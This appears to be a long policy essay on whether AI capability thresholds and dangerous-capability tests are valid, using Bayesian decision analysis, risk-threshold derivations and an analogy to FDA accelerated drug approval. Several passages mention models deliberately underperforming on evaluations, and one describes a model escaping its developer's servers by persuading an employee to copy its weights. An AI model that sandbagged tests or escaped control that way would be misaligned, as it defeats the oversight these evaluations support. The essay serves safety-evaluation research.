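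Under stricter or more generous grading, the verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". All three graders agreed on 60 percent of the scores, but this is less impressive than it sounds because almost 79 percent of all individual grades were the middle one, "proceed with caution".

Weapons tests are in a better position, since Karnofsky has at least described an idealised experiment that would serve as a gold standard. But ethics limits testing in both fields. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. Because the harm could be irreversible, they recommend sustained investment in better tests and explicitly reject treating weak evidence as grounds for inaction.

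### Scales without equal units

Even a test of the right capability may not measure it in equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no current measure of AI capability has equal steps. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that going from 60 to 70 percent on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as going from 80 to 90.

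Lewis separates two inferences, one from a score to what the test measures and another from that to what people care about. Sprint times measure running speed in equal units, and speed helps a footballer, but doubling a player's speed wouldn't make him exactly twice as good at football. Differences in score can represent differences in capability only if both inferences are extremely precise.

More sophisticated measures have the same trouble. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming that

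score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. If α is 1, scores of 27, 50 and 88 percent put a model about one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, level with it and two units above it. The size of these units depends on the choice of curve, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well.

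METR's time horizon looks more promising because it is measured in minutes. It is the time people need for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, that single version update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, which Lewis considers implausible.

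He does accept that scores can put models in roughly the right order, and he observes that people mostly use exam results as rankings or as passes and fails. A cut score also depends only on the order of scores. If g is any function that always increases, a score s is at or above the cut score c exactly when g(s) is at or above g(c), so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which models reach the cut score.

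The choice of scale does affect anything that depends on the distance from the cut score. Suppose a developer starts applying safeguards 10 percentage points before the cut score. On Epoch's curve, again with α equal to 1, the gap between 70 and 80 percent is about 0.54 units, and between 85 and 95 percent it is about 1.21, more than twice as wide. Nobody knows whether percentages or Epoch's units are closer to real capability, so Anthropic was probably right to drop its fixed buffer. Forecasts of when a model will reach the cut score have the same weakness.

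Lewis also points out in a footnote that forecasters often choose a value on some measure, such as a time horizon, and extrapolate the trend until it gets there. The extrapolation may be sound, but the claim that something important happens at that value needs its own evidence, and a precise-looking trend can distract people from asking for that evidence.

### What the charge establishes

This research shows that a developer can't justify a decision just by reporting that a model scored above or below some number, whether the result is reassuring or alarming. The line may still be in the right place, and a model above it may still be dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, so critics of a particular weapons test still have to find the faults in that test.

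Calling a threshold arbitrary can refer to any of several faults, and they need different remedies.

An undefined construct is the least excusable fault because it is the easiest to fix. The developer has to write a definition, which requires expertise and some unpleasant choices, such as what chance of success to give the hypothetical novice, but no new experiments.

A better definition won't justify a cut score that lacks support. OpenAI's researchers, for example, chose a cut score of 8 out of 10 in their early study of biological threats. Defending that number would require evidence about what people can do with models that score 6, 8 or 9, and an explicit judgment about how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one.

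An unsupported link to harm is harder for an AI developer to address, because much of the relevant evidence lies outside AI. Suppose trials showed conclusively that models scoring above 80 percent double a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work. The construct would be clear and the cut score would have a basis. But if controls on materials were tight enough to stop every novice anyway, the developer's safeguards might still prevent almost no harm, and asking the model more questions wouldn't reveal this.

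### When an ordering is enough

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a yes-or-no trigger only needs a test that ranks models near the threshold. A developer can then tell whether a model is on the dangerous side without knowing how far over it is. This is a good answer to the complaint about unequal units, provided the test ranks those models correctly.

Saturated tests often don't separate the best models reliably. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. The best models' scores bunch together on such tests, so small differences may be noise. These are also the models a developer is most likely to worry about.

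A test can also rank models well overall and still misclassify those near the threshold. If a test ranks ten models perfectly by danger except that it swaps the fifth and sixth, its rank correlation with the true order is 0.99. But if the threshold lies between those two models, the test clears a dangerous model and blocks a harmless one. Deliberate underperformance could cause a larger error, because it could move a very capable model far down the ranking.

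Finally, ranking models by test score doesn't show where danger begins. Early thermometer makers could calibrate against the freezing and boiling points of water, and Lewis notes that AI has few such anchors. An uplift trial can provide one. If a model gave novices almost no help in a good trial, a model that scores clearly lower on a relevant, unsaturated test probably wouldn't help them much either, as long as it didn't deliberately underperform and had similar tools. The developer can then reasonably rule the capability out from the ranking alone, even if the test's points don't represent equal amounts of capability.

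The reply is much weaker for a new model that outperforms every model anyone has studied this way. The ordering then shows only that the new model is more capable than some models that appeared harmless, which is true of nearly every new leading model, whether or not it is dangerous.

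## The middle position: commit now, state the assumptions and check them on a schedule

Developers regularly must make decisions about new models whose test scores nobody knows how to interpret. Some researchers would let them use a threshold anyway, if they publish the assumptions that connect the test to the danger and keep checking that those assumptions hold.

Suppose a developer announces that it will treat any score below 60 percent on its troubleshooting test as reassuring, because a model scoring that low should add less than 10 percentage points to a novice's chance of completing a harmless stand-in task. It also names an outside group that will run a trial by next June to check this assumption. The developer may be wrong, but because it published the assumption as well as the cut score, other people know what result would refute it.

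### Starting from acceptable risk

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of harm. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then make their decisions mainly by the capability thresholds.

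They start from risk because capability is only a proxy for it. A model's danger also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. When they wrote, companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

Risk thresholds also let a company express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and be equally careful about both. If it sets capability thresholds for each area separately, it may accept far more risk in one than in the other without noticing. Fixing a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing an inconvenient estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

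Other industries usually compare risk estimates directly with risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on this for AI because the estimates are so poor, partly since companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues consider model test results much less uncertain. This is true of the scores, but less clearly true of the capabilities that developers infer from them.

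For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company could keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it had good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. This is sensible given how weak the estimates are, but it also gives companies an excuse to ignore inconvenient ones. Koessler and colleagues recognise that companies could also produce artificially low estimates, and suggest involving outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different stages of an attack. Ideally, they would have regulators set the limits, since the public bears the risk.

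### A worked derivation

To derive a capability threshold, someone has to choose a risk threshold, model how capability leads to harm, and find the capability level at which risk would exceed the risk threshold without safeguards. Suppose a regulator does this for an AI model that could help novices make a biological weapon.

The AI regulator could borrow the risk threshold from another industry, but the choice of industry matters greatly. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators treat one in a million as acceptable and one in 10,000 as unacceptable. If the AI regulator adopted the more lenient British figure, a model could raise the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people by at most one in 10,000.

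The regulator also needs a model of the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses three kinds of quantity: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to succeed, and how much harm results. With the amount of harm fixed at 1,000 deaths, a simple version is

extra attacks per year = N × u × q,

where N is the number of novices who try each year with the model's help, u is how much the model raises each one's chance of producing the weapon, and q is the chance that a novice who has the weapon manages to kill 1,000 people with it. When the result is far below one, it is about the same as the added yearly probability of an attack.

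| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable rise in yearly probability | 0.0001 | Borrowed from British transport rules; that it suits AI is a guess |
| N, novices who try each year | 5 | Guess |
| q, chance that a finished weapon kills 1,000 people | 10 percent | Guess |
| Novice's chance of producing the weapon without the model | 0.1 percent | Guess |

The largest acceptable value of u is 0.0001 / (5 × 0.1) = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. A model would therefore reach the capability threshold if it raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need more than 400,000 people in each group to detect such a difference reliably. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total.

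The answer is also very sensitive to the guesses. The acceptable increase is 2 percentage points if N and q are both ten times too high, and 0.0002 percentage points if both are ten times too low. A threshold derived this way isn't necessarily more accurate than one chosen by intuition, though it may look more rigorous.

The derivation is more useful for locating disagreements. Karnofsky's illustrative threshold was a 10 percent chance of success for the novice. With the same guesses, a model at that level would add about 0.05 attacks per year (one every 20 years), 500 times the borrowed limit. Someone who wants to keep the 10 percent figure can argue that far fewer people would try, or that a finished weapon would rarely kill so many. They can also argue that AI's benefits justify a higher limit, which Koessler and colleagues accept as legitimate. An intelligence agency may know something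 about how many people would try, but it could add little to an argument about the word "meaningful".

The regulator also has to choose a baseline for measuring increases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers use different baselines, and that a shifting baseline can let the total risk grow unnoticed. Suppose ten successive models each add 0.015 percentage points to a novice's chance compared with the model before. Each increase is under the limit of 0.02, but together they add 0.15. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem because its baseline is fixed.

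Even with a good baseline and good estimates, the regulator would have only a success rate for novices and would still need to know which test scores correspond to it.

### The assumptions behind a reassuring test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, focus on this link. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind any claim that tests show a model to be safe. Outside experts would then review the justifications. For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions:

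- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task, the safer task that stands in for the dangerous one, can't do the dangerous task either.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

The assumption about the proxy task is that a model can't do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy task, so the assumption fails if there is another way to do the dangerous task.

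When the worry is that people will misuse a model, evaluators have a reasonable chance of defending this assumption. They can ask specialists which steps stop most people, and look for ways around those steps. They have to understand the possible routes as well as an attacker would. That is difficult if the attacker is a well-funded state, but they are still trying to anticipate other humans.

An AI system acting on its own might reach a goal by a route that no human would think of. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could escape from its developer's servers, so they test whether it can exploit software flaws as a human hacker would. A model that fails this test might still escape by persuading an employee to copy its weights. The evaluators can add a persuasion test, but to defend the assumption that their tests cover every route, they would have to rule out all others, including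 those people would overlook. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently do this.

Drawing out a model's full ability is harder in the autonomous case too. Evaluators testing for misuse can give themselves advantages over the public, such as permission to train the model further and a version of it without safety training. If they still can't get dangerous help from it, an attacker with only monitored access probably can't either. When the concern is what the model might do autonomously, there is no human attacker to compare against, so evaluators have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. They may not know the best methods for this, and the model may deliberately underperform.

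Predictions about future models need even more assumptions, including that early signs of a dangerous capability will appear far enough ahead of it for a test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the signs and the capability could appear together if they have a common cause, and that nobody can reliably predict the size of the gap between them.

Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if a developer could not justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. They think many of these assumptions can't be justified well today, especially for autonomous systems, so a regulator that followed this rule strictly would probably have to stop frontier development now. That may be the right policy, but justifying it would require comparing the danger with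 what would be lost by stopping, which they don't attempt.

A regulator could adopt the disclosure requirement without the automatic halt. A developer that failed to justify an assumption could no longer cite the test as evidence of safety, and would need safeguards or other evidence. It could still run the test, which Barnett and Thiergart also favour, because a high score can be a useful warning even when a low score isn't reassuring.

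### What developers publish and what experts want

Published frameworks contain little of this. Stelling and colleagues graded them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In the 2026 revision, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent.

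None of the twelve companies states both an amount of harm and the probability of that harm it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI names more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but neither gives the acceptable probability needed to derive a threshold. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. No company scored above 50 percent for showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the risk within its limit.

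*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that a threshold is specific enough if several evaluators with the same resources would agree that a model had crossed it. At least one company, Google DeepMind, has moved away from this standard. Its threshold on automating AI research used to include the example of doubling the rate of progress seen between 2020 and 2024, but Stelling and colleagues found that the next version referred only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates.

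Developers also say little about their assumptions. The criterion closest to *Declare and Justify* is whether a company explains what has to be true for its protections against loss of control to work. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. Google DeepMind got 50 percent for acknowledging that such assumptions exist, though it didn't list the ones behind particular protections.

Some companies do better on scheduling. Anthropic got full marks for committing to test its models both at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power, and the South Korean company Naver got 90 percent for a similar commitment. But testing models regularly doesn't check whether the tests themselves are valid. If troubleshooting questions are a poor guide to what novices can do, a developer that asks them every six months will make the same mistake each time.

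Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is closer to what the middle position requires, because it provides for changing thresholds and safeguards through regular reassessment as society adapts to AI. A company would need to track how society is adapting, but ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for monitoring risk factors outside their models, such as attackers' abilities.

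These scores rate public documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in them. The scores also involve judgment. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. They suggest that some scores for risk analysis are low because the necessary methods don't exist yet. The lack of methods is a fair excuse for not publishing a probability of catastrophe, but a weak one for not listing assumptions, which requires no new science.

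Experts broadly support the demands that the frameworks fail to meet. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists in government, business, academia and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
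| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Evaluators should check models against thresholds at regular intervals | 1.41 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Uplift studies should inform capability thresholds | 0.61 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
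| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents agreed much more strongly that thresholds need a justification than that the justification should start from acceptable risk. Private-sector respondents were about neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents mildly favoured it (0.70). The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

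Schuett and colleagues didn't ask experts whether thresholds are a good idea, so their survey is better evidence of how experts would design them. Schuett also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds, so the survey's statements may partly reflect that paper's framing of the problem.

### The precedent of accelerated drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a version of the middle position since 1992. It can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that a surrogate doesn't directly measure a benefit to the patient, but for accelerated approval it must be "reasonably likely" to predict one. The manufacturer must then run confirmatory trials to test whether patients benefit. The FDA has approved more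 than 300 drugs this way.

Patients gained a lot from not having to wait. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimate that early access gave patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, about 76,000 more years of life by the end of 2022. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

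Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gains. About 45 percent of the patients received a drug for a use in which it lengthened survival, and 17 percent received one for a use that later lost its approval. *The therapeutic futility paradox* describes an earlier study with a similar result. Of 46 cancer uses with more than five years of follow-up, 43 percent showed a clinical benefit in later trials.

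Confirmation was often late or weak. Naci and colleagues cite research that found no completed confirmatory trials for nearly half of the uses granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020. In more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trials relied on surrogates again. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* points to growing evidence that common surrogates, such as the time before a cancer gets worse, don't reliably track survival in most settings.

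Failed trials didn't always lead to prompt action either. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes concern about how slowly uses lose their approval after a trial fails. *SurroPilot* (2026) counts 31 cancer drugs that have lost an accelerated approval since the programme began in 1992, 25 of them since 2020. Everyone involved knew what the assumption was and how to test it, but it still wasn't tested on time.

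AI developers would find confirmation much harder, mainly because biological attacks are too rare to count the way cancer trials count deaths. Even if a model added 5 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack, the chance of seeing none in ten years would still be about 60 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that safety tests have the same problem. The rarer a harmful answer is, the less a developer learns from a fixed number of prompts that produce none.

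An uplift study on a harmless task is the nearest substitute, but it is also a proxy. Kaur borrows from medicine the requirement that a proxy predict the real outcome in the population of interest, and no ethical trial can show how well volunteers' results predict what terrorists could do.

Drugs also stay the same while researchers study them, whereas a developer may have replaced a model by the time its trial ends. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. A cancer patient with few alternatives may reasonably accept the risk of an uncertain drug, but the victims of an attack would not have agreed to the risk. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence before releasing a model than before approving a cancer drug.

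The FDA's response to late trials does carry over to AI. In draft guidance issued between 2023 and 2025, the agency said it expects confirmatory trials to be under way when it grants approval. An AI developer could likewise start its validation study before it relies on a threshold, and commit in advance to what happens if the study is late. For example, the developer with the 60 percent cut score could promise that if the outside trial hasn't finished by June, it will stop treating lower scores as reassuring and apply the safeguards until the trial is done. It would then have a strong reason to finish on time, because a delay would require it to apply the safeguards even to models that score below the cut.

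## How accurate must a test be before it should change a decision?

If a developer promises to apply safeguards whenever its validation study runs late, safeguards become the default, and the developer needs a trustworthy test result to leave them off. Whether this is the right default depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous, how much harm the safeguards prevent and what drawbacks they have. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to treat a patient before they know what is wrong, and they have had a method for making that decision since the 1970s.

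### Acting without a test

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces the method to 1975, when the physicians Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. If the disease is more likely than that, the doctor should treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula as

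threshold probability = 1 / (1 + B/H),

where B is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and H is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't.

For an AI model, let c be the cost of the safeguards, which the developer pays whether or not the model is dangerous, and let L be the loss they avert if it is. Then B is L − c, H is c, and the formula simplifies to a rule for action. The developer should apply the safeguards when

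p > c / L,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Comparing the two options directly gives the same answer, since safeguards cost c for certain and leaving them off costs p × L on average.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model could coach a novice through making a weapon (all numbers here are invented). Safeguards impose a loss of 1 unit, but avert a loss of 50 units if the model is dangerous. The developer should therefore apply them if the chance of danger is above 1/50, or 2 percent. At 5 percent, the expected loss without safeguards is 2.5 units, so the developer should apply them even though it has run no test and they will probably prove unnecessary.

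The averted loss is easy to get wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm the disease does. Here, the 5 percent is the chance that the model has the capability, and the 50 is an average over all the cases in which it does, including those in which nobody uses it for an attack. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 5,000 units and a dangerous, unprotected model had a 1 percent chance of leading to one, the average would be 50. Someone who also lowers the 5 percent because attacks are rare has counted their rarity twice. L should also include only the loss that the safeguards would prevent. If they would stop only half of the attacks, L is 25 and the line moves to 4 percent.

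Calculating a threshold can give a very different answer from intuition. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. The calculated thresholds were around a 2 to 3 percent chance of disease, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. In a small Rwandan study, adding regret and financial cost to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent, still far below the 52.5 percent that the doctors named by intuition.

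An AI developer could easily err in the same direction for a less sympathetic reason, because it pays for the safeguards while other people would suffer most of the harm. A company that says it has seen too little evidence of danger to act may be using a threshold many times higher than its own estimates of cost and harm would support.

### When a test result matters

Suppose the developer in the example now has a test that correctly flags 90 percent of dangerous models (its catch rate) and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply by counting. Of 1,000 models like the developer's, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless.

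| | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 45 | 190 | 19 percent |
| Test clears the model | 5 | 760 | 0.65 percent |

A clean result lowers the chance of danger from 5 percent to about 0.65 percent. That is below the 2 percent line, so the developer can leave the safeguards off. Over the 1,000 models, it applies safeguards to 235 at 1 each and suffers a loss of 50 on five others. The total is 485, or 0.485 per model, compared with 1 per model without the test.

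All of the saving comes from clean results, because the developer was going to apply safeguards anyway. A flag raises its concern but doesn't change what it does. The catch rate matters so much in the example because it largely determines whether a clean result can be trusted.

If the test catches only 50 percent of dangerous models, it clears 25 of them along with the 760 harmless ones. A cleared model then has about a 3.2 percent chance of being dangerous. This is lower than 5 percent but still above the line for applying safeguards, so the developer should apply them whatever the test result. Following the test instead would have an expected cost of 1.465 per model, which is higher than the cost of applying the safeguards to every model without testing.

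Somewhere between 50 and 90 percent, a clean result becomes good enough. If s is the catch rate and f is the share of harmless models that the test flags, a clean result justifies leaving the safeguards off when

(1 − s) / (1 − f) < [c / (L − c)] × [(1 − p) / p].

The right-hand side is 1/49 × 19, or about 0.39. With f at 20 percent, the test can miss at most 31 percent of dangerous models, so the break-even catch rate is about 69 percent, which is a fairly undemanding standard.

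The requirement quickly becomes harder to meet as the stakes rise. Kaur derives an equivalent rule for deciding whether to release a model after a safety test. In one example, a regulator starts at even odds that the model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. To justify release, a clean result would have to lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model gave harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts, and an acceptable model to half as many, the test would need at least 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If the unsafe model's rate were 1 in 10,000, and the acceptable model's were still half that, the test would need more than 92,000.

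Whether a test is worth running also depends on the starting probability. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added two thresholds to their original one. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is useful only between these two, where its result can move the probability across the original threshold and change the decision.

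In the example, the test with a 90 percent catch rate is useful if the starting probability is between about 0.45 and 14 percent. At 0.3 percent, even a flagged model would stay below the line, and at 20 percent, even a cleared model would stay above it. For the test with a 50 percent catch rate, the useful range shrinks to roughly 0.8 to 3 percent, which excludes the developer's starting probability of 5 percent.

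A developer that started with a 1 percent estimate of danger would leave the safeguards off by default, and only a flag from the test could change that decision. A flag from the 90 percent test would raise the estimate to about 4 percent and justify safeguards. Even a flag from the 50 percent test would raise it to about 2.5 percent, just enough to justify them. So a test that is useless for ruling danger out at one starting probability can be good enough for ruling it in at another, and nobody can call a test accurate enough without stating the probability they started with.

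### Testing again after a flag

In the example, retesting a model that has failed a safety test helps less than its developer might expect. A flagged model has a 19 percent chance of being dangerous, which is above the 14 percent limit. If a second test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, clears the model, the chance is still about 2.9 percent. To bring it below 2 percent, a second test with the same false-alarm rate would have to catch at least 93 percent of dangerous models.

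*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), whose lead authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, proposes starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or point to higher risk. This is meant to satisfy EU law, which requires the burden of a measure to be proportionate to its purpose. For cyberattacks, a regulator might first ask for a test that gives the model specific segments of code containing planted flaws, and ask for a more realistic and expensive test only if the model passes.

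The arithmetic supports this order if the later tests are much better at catching dangerous models. Several clean results from mediocre tests could also lower the probability that the model is dangerous, but only if the tests fail for different reasons. If the developer's prompting is too weak to bring out a model's abilities in one test, it will probably be too weak in the others.

Mougan and colleagues consider it an open challenge to measure how informative a test is and weigh that against its burden. Comparing expected costs is one way to do this. The test with a 90 percent catch rate lowers the developer's expected cost by 0.515 per model, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. The test with a 50 percent catch rate isn't worth running even if it is free, because its result wouldn't change the developer's decision.

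### What saturation does to a positive result

As models improve, harmless ones also start to pass tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose the developer's test now flags every dangerous model and 95 percent of the harmless ones. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, it flags those 50 and about 903 harmless ones. A flag then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to only about 5.2 percent.

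Kaur describes the limiting case, in which a procedure gives the same result equally often for safe and unsafe models and so provides no evidence about whether a model is safe. The saturated test in the example is slightly better, because its rare clean results are completely trustworthy and save the developer about 0.05 per model. But passing a test of dangerous knowledge, which might have been alarming when most models failed, now provides almost no evidence of danger. Conversely, when a test is so hard that every model fails, failing it isn't reassuring.

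After a flag from the saturated test, the developer should still apply the safeguards, because its initial estimate of 5 percent was already above the line. If its initial estimate had been 1 percent, the flag would have raised it to about 1.05 percent, and the developer should have left the safeguards off.

The same reasoning applies to precautionary activation, in which a developer applies safeguards because it can't rule a capability out. An uninformative test doesn't change the probability that the model has the capability, so "we cannot rule it out" justifies safeguards only if the capability was likely enough before the test. Often it may well have been, since a model that is better than its predecessors at nearly everything is presumably more likely to have the dangerous capability too. But the developer has to make that argument separately, and outsiders can't assess its decision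 unless it gives at least a rough probability.

### What validation is worth

So far the developer has known its test's catch rate, but the complaint about unvalidated tests is that developers don't know it. Suppose instead that the developer thinks the rate is equally likely to be 90 or 50 percent. It can ignore the test, follow it as it stands, or find out the true rate and then decide whether to follow it.

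| What the developer does | Expected cost if the catch rate is 90 percent | Expected cost if it is 50 percent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies safeguards to every model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the test without validating it | 0.485 | 1.465 | 0.975 |
| Learns the catch rate, then decides | 0.485 | 1 | 0.7425 |

Following the unvalidated test saves 0.025 compared with ignoring it. Learning the rate first saves 0.2575, about ten times as much, because the developer can then ignore the test if it is bad. The difference, 0.2325, is the most that validation is worth to a developer with only one such decision to make. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the general version of this quantity the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the expected benefit of learning one uncertain input exactly.

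The 0.025 is also sensitive to how likely the developer thinks each catch rate is. If the developer thought the lower rate slightly more likely, at 60 percent to 40, the average catch rate would be 66 percent. This is below break-even, so the developer should ignore the test until someone has validated it. Validation would still be worth about 0.21.

In this example, learning the catch rate saves nothing if no decision depends on the test. A developer that will apply safeguards regardless of the result loses 1 under either catch rate, and one that will release the model unprotected regardless has an expected loss of 2.5 under either. This calculation supports the complaint about measurements that nobody has agreed to act on. The study could still be useful later if it changed how the developer used the test.

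Studies also take time, and the delay can outweigh the benefit of a more precise result. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compared two hypothetical toxicity tests for a chemical. A rough test cost $5,000 and took a year, and a much more precise one cost $5 million and took five years. For a regulator who weighed health benefits against the cost of controls and knew little about the chemical, the rough test reduced the expected cost to society by about $7 billion. The precise test increased it by about $2.3 billion, because people remained exposed during the five years of testing. When the regulator knew more at the start, delay cost less and the precise test became worthwhile.

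These figures depend on regulation waiting for the test. An AI developer can avoid most of the cost of delay by keeping safeguards on while the study runs. In the example, releasing the model without them during that time costs an extra 1.5 on average, which is more than validation would save over the next six decisions. With safeguards on, the developer gives up only the savings that a good test would have allowed.

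The study's results also have to stay valid for long enough to recover its cost. If it costs as much as one set of safeguards, it pays for itself after five decisions. A developer that releases several models a year could recover the cost fairly soon, but only if the catch rate measured on the old models still applies to the new ones. A slow wet-lab trial whose results are out of date after two releases wouldn't be worth its cost on these numbers.

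### What this concedes to each side

Supporters of early commitments are right that a developer doesn't have to validate its tests before it acts. Whether to act on the available evidence and whether to pay for more are separate questions, and *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* treats them separately for new medical technologies. In the example, the developer should apply safeguards today and also commission a study if the price is reasonable.

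But this is a weaker defence of capability thresholds than it appears. The developer applies safeguards because of its starting probability and its estimates of cost and loss, and it uses the test only to decide whether it can stop. An unvalidated test is least useful for that purpose. The need to act under uncertainty is a reason to apply safeguards, so a company misuses the argument if it cites that need when it adopts a threshold and then releases a model without safeguards because of a low score on an unvalidated test.

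The critics are therefore right to distrust reassuring results, and in the example they are right by a factor of about ten. But a developer can make a justified decision before its tests are valid, and validation doesn't have to be precise. To decide whether to trust a clean result, the developer needs to know only whether the catch rate is above or below 69 percent. The decision would be the same at 75 percent as at 95. A study too small to estimate the rate precisely might still show which side of 69 percent the rate is on.

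Under the middle position, a developer that publishes its assumptions could include the catch rate its test would need and explain how it calculated that rate.

### How far to trust the numbers

The starting probability and the averted loss are guesses, and the break-even catch rate is sensitive to both.

| Starting probability | Averted loss | Line | Catch rate needed to trust a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
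| 5 percent | 50 | 2 percent | 69 percent |
| 10 percent | 50 | 2 percent | 85 percent |
| 20 percent | 50 | 2 percent | 93 percent |
| 5 percent | 100 | 1 percent | 85 percent |
| 5 percent | 500 | 0.2 percent | 97 percent |

Well-informed people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about either guess. If one person thinks the averted loss is 50 and another thinks it is 500, the first can reasonably rely on a test that the second should reject, and no study of the test will settle their disagreement.

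Even so, a company that refuses to guess how likely a model is to be dangerous still makes decisions that are consistent only with some guesses. Koessler and colleagues point out that releasing a model necessarily means accepting some level of risk. If safeguards cost 1 and avert a loss of 50, and the company leaves them off after a clean result from a test that catches 70 percent of dangerous models, it is acting as if the probability of danger before the test were below about 5 percent. People who think danger was more likely can then dispute that figure. Until somebody has better numbers, making these assumptions explicit is probably the best use of the calculation.

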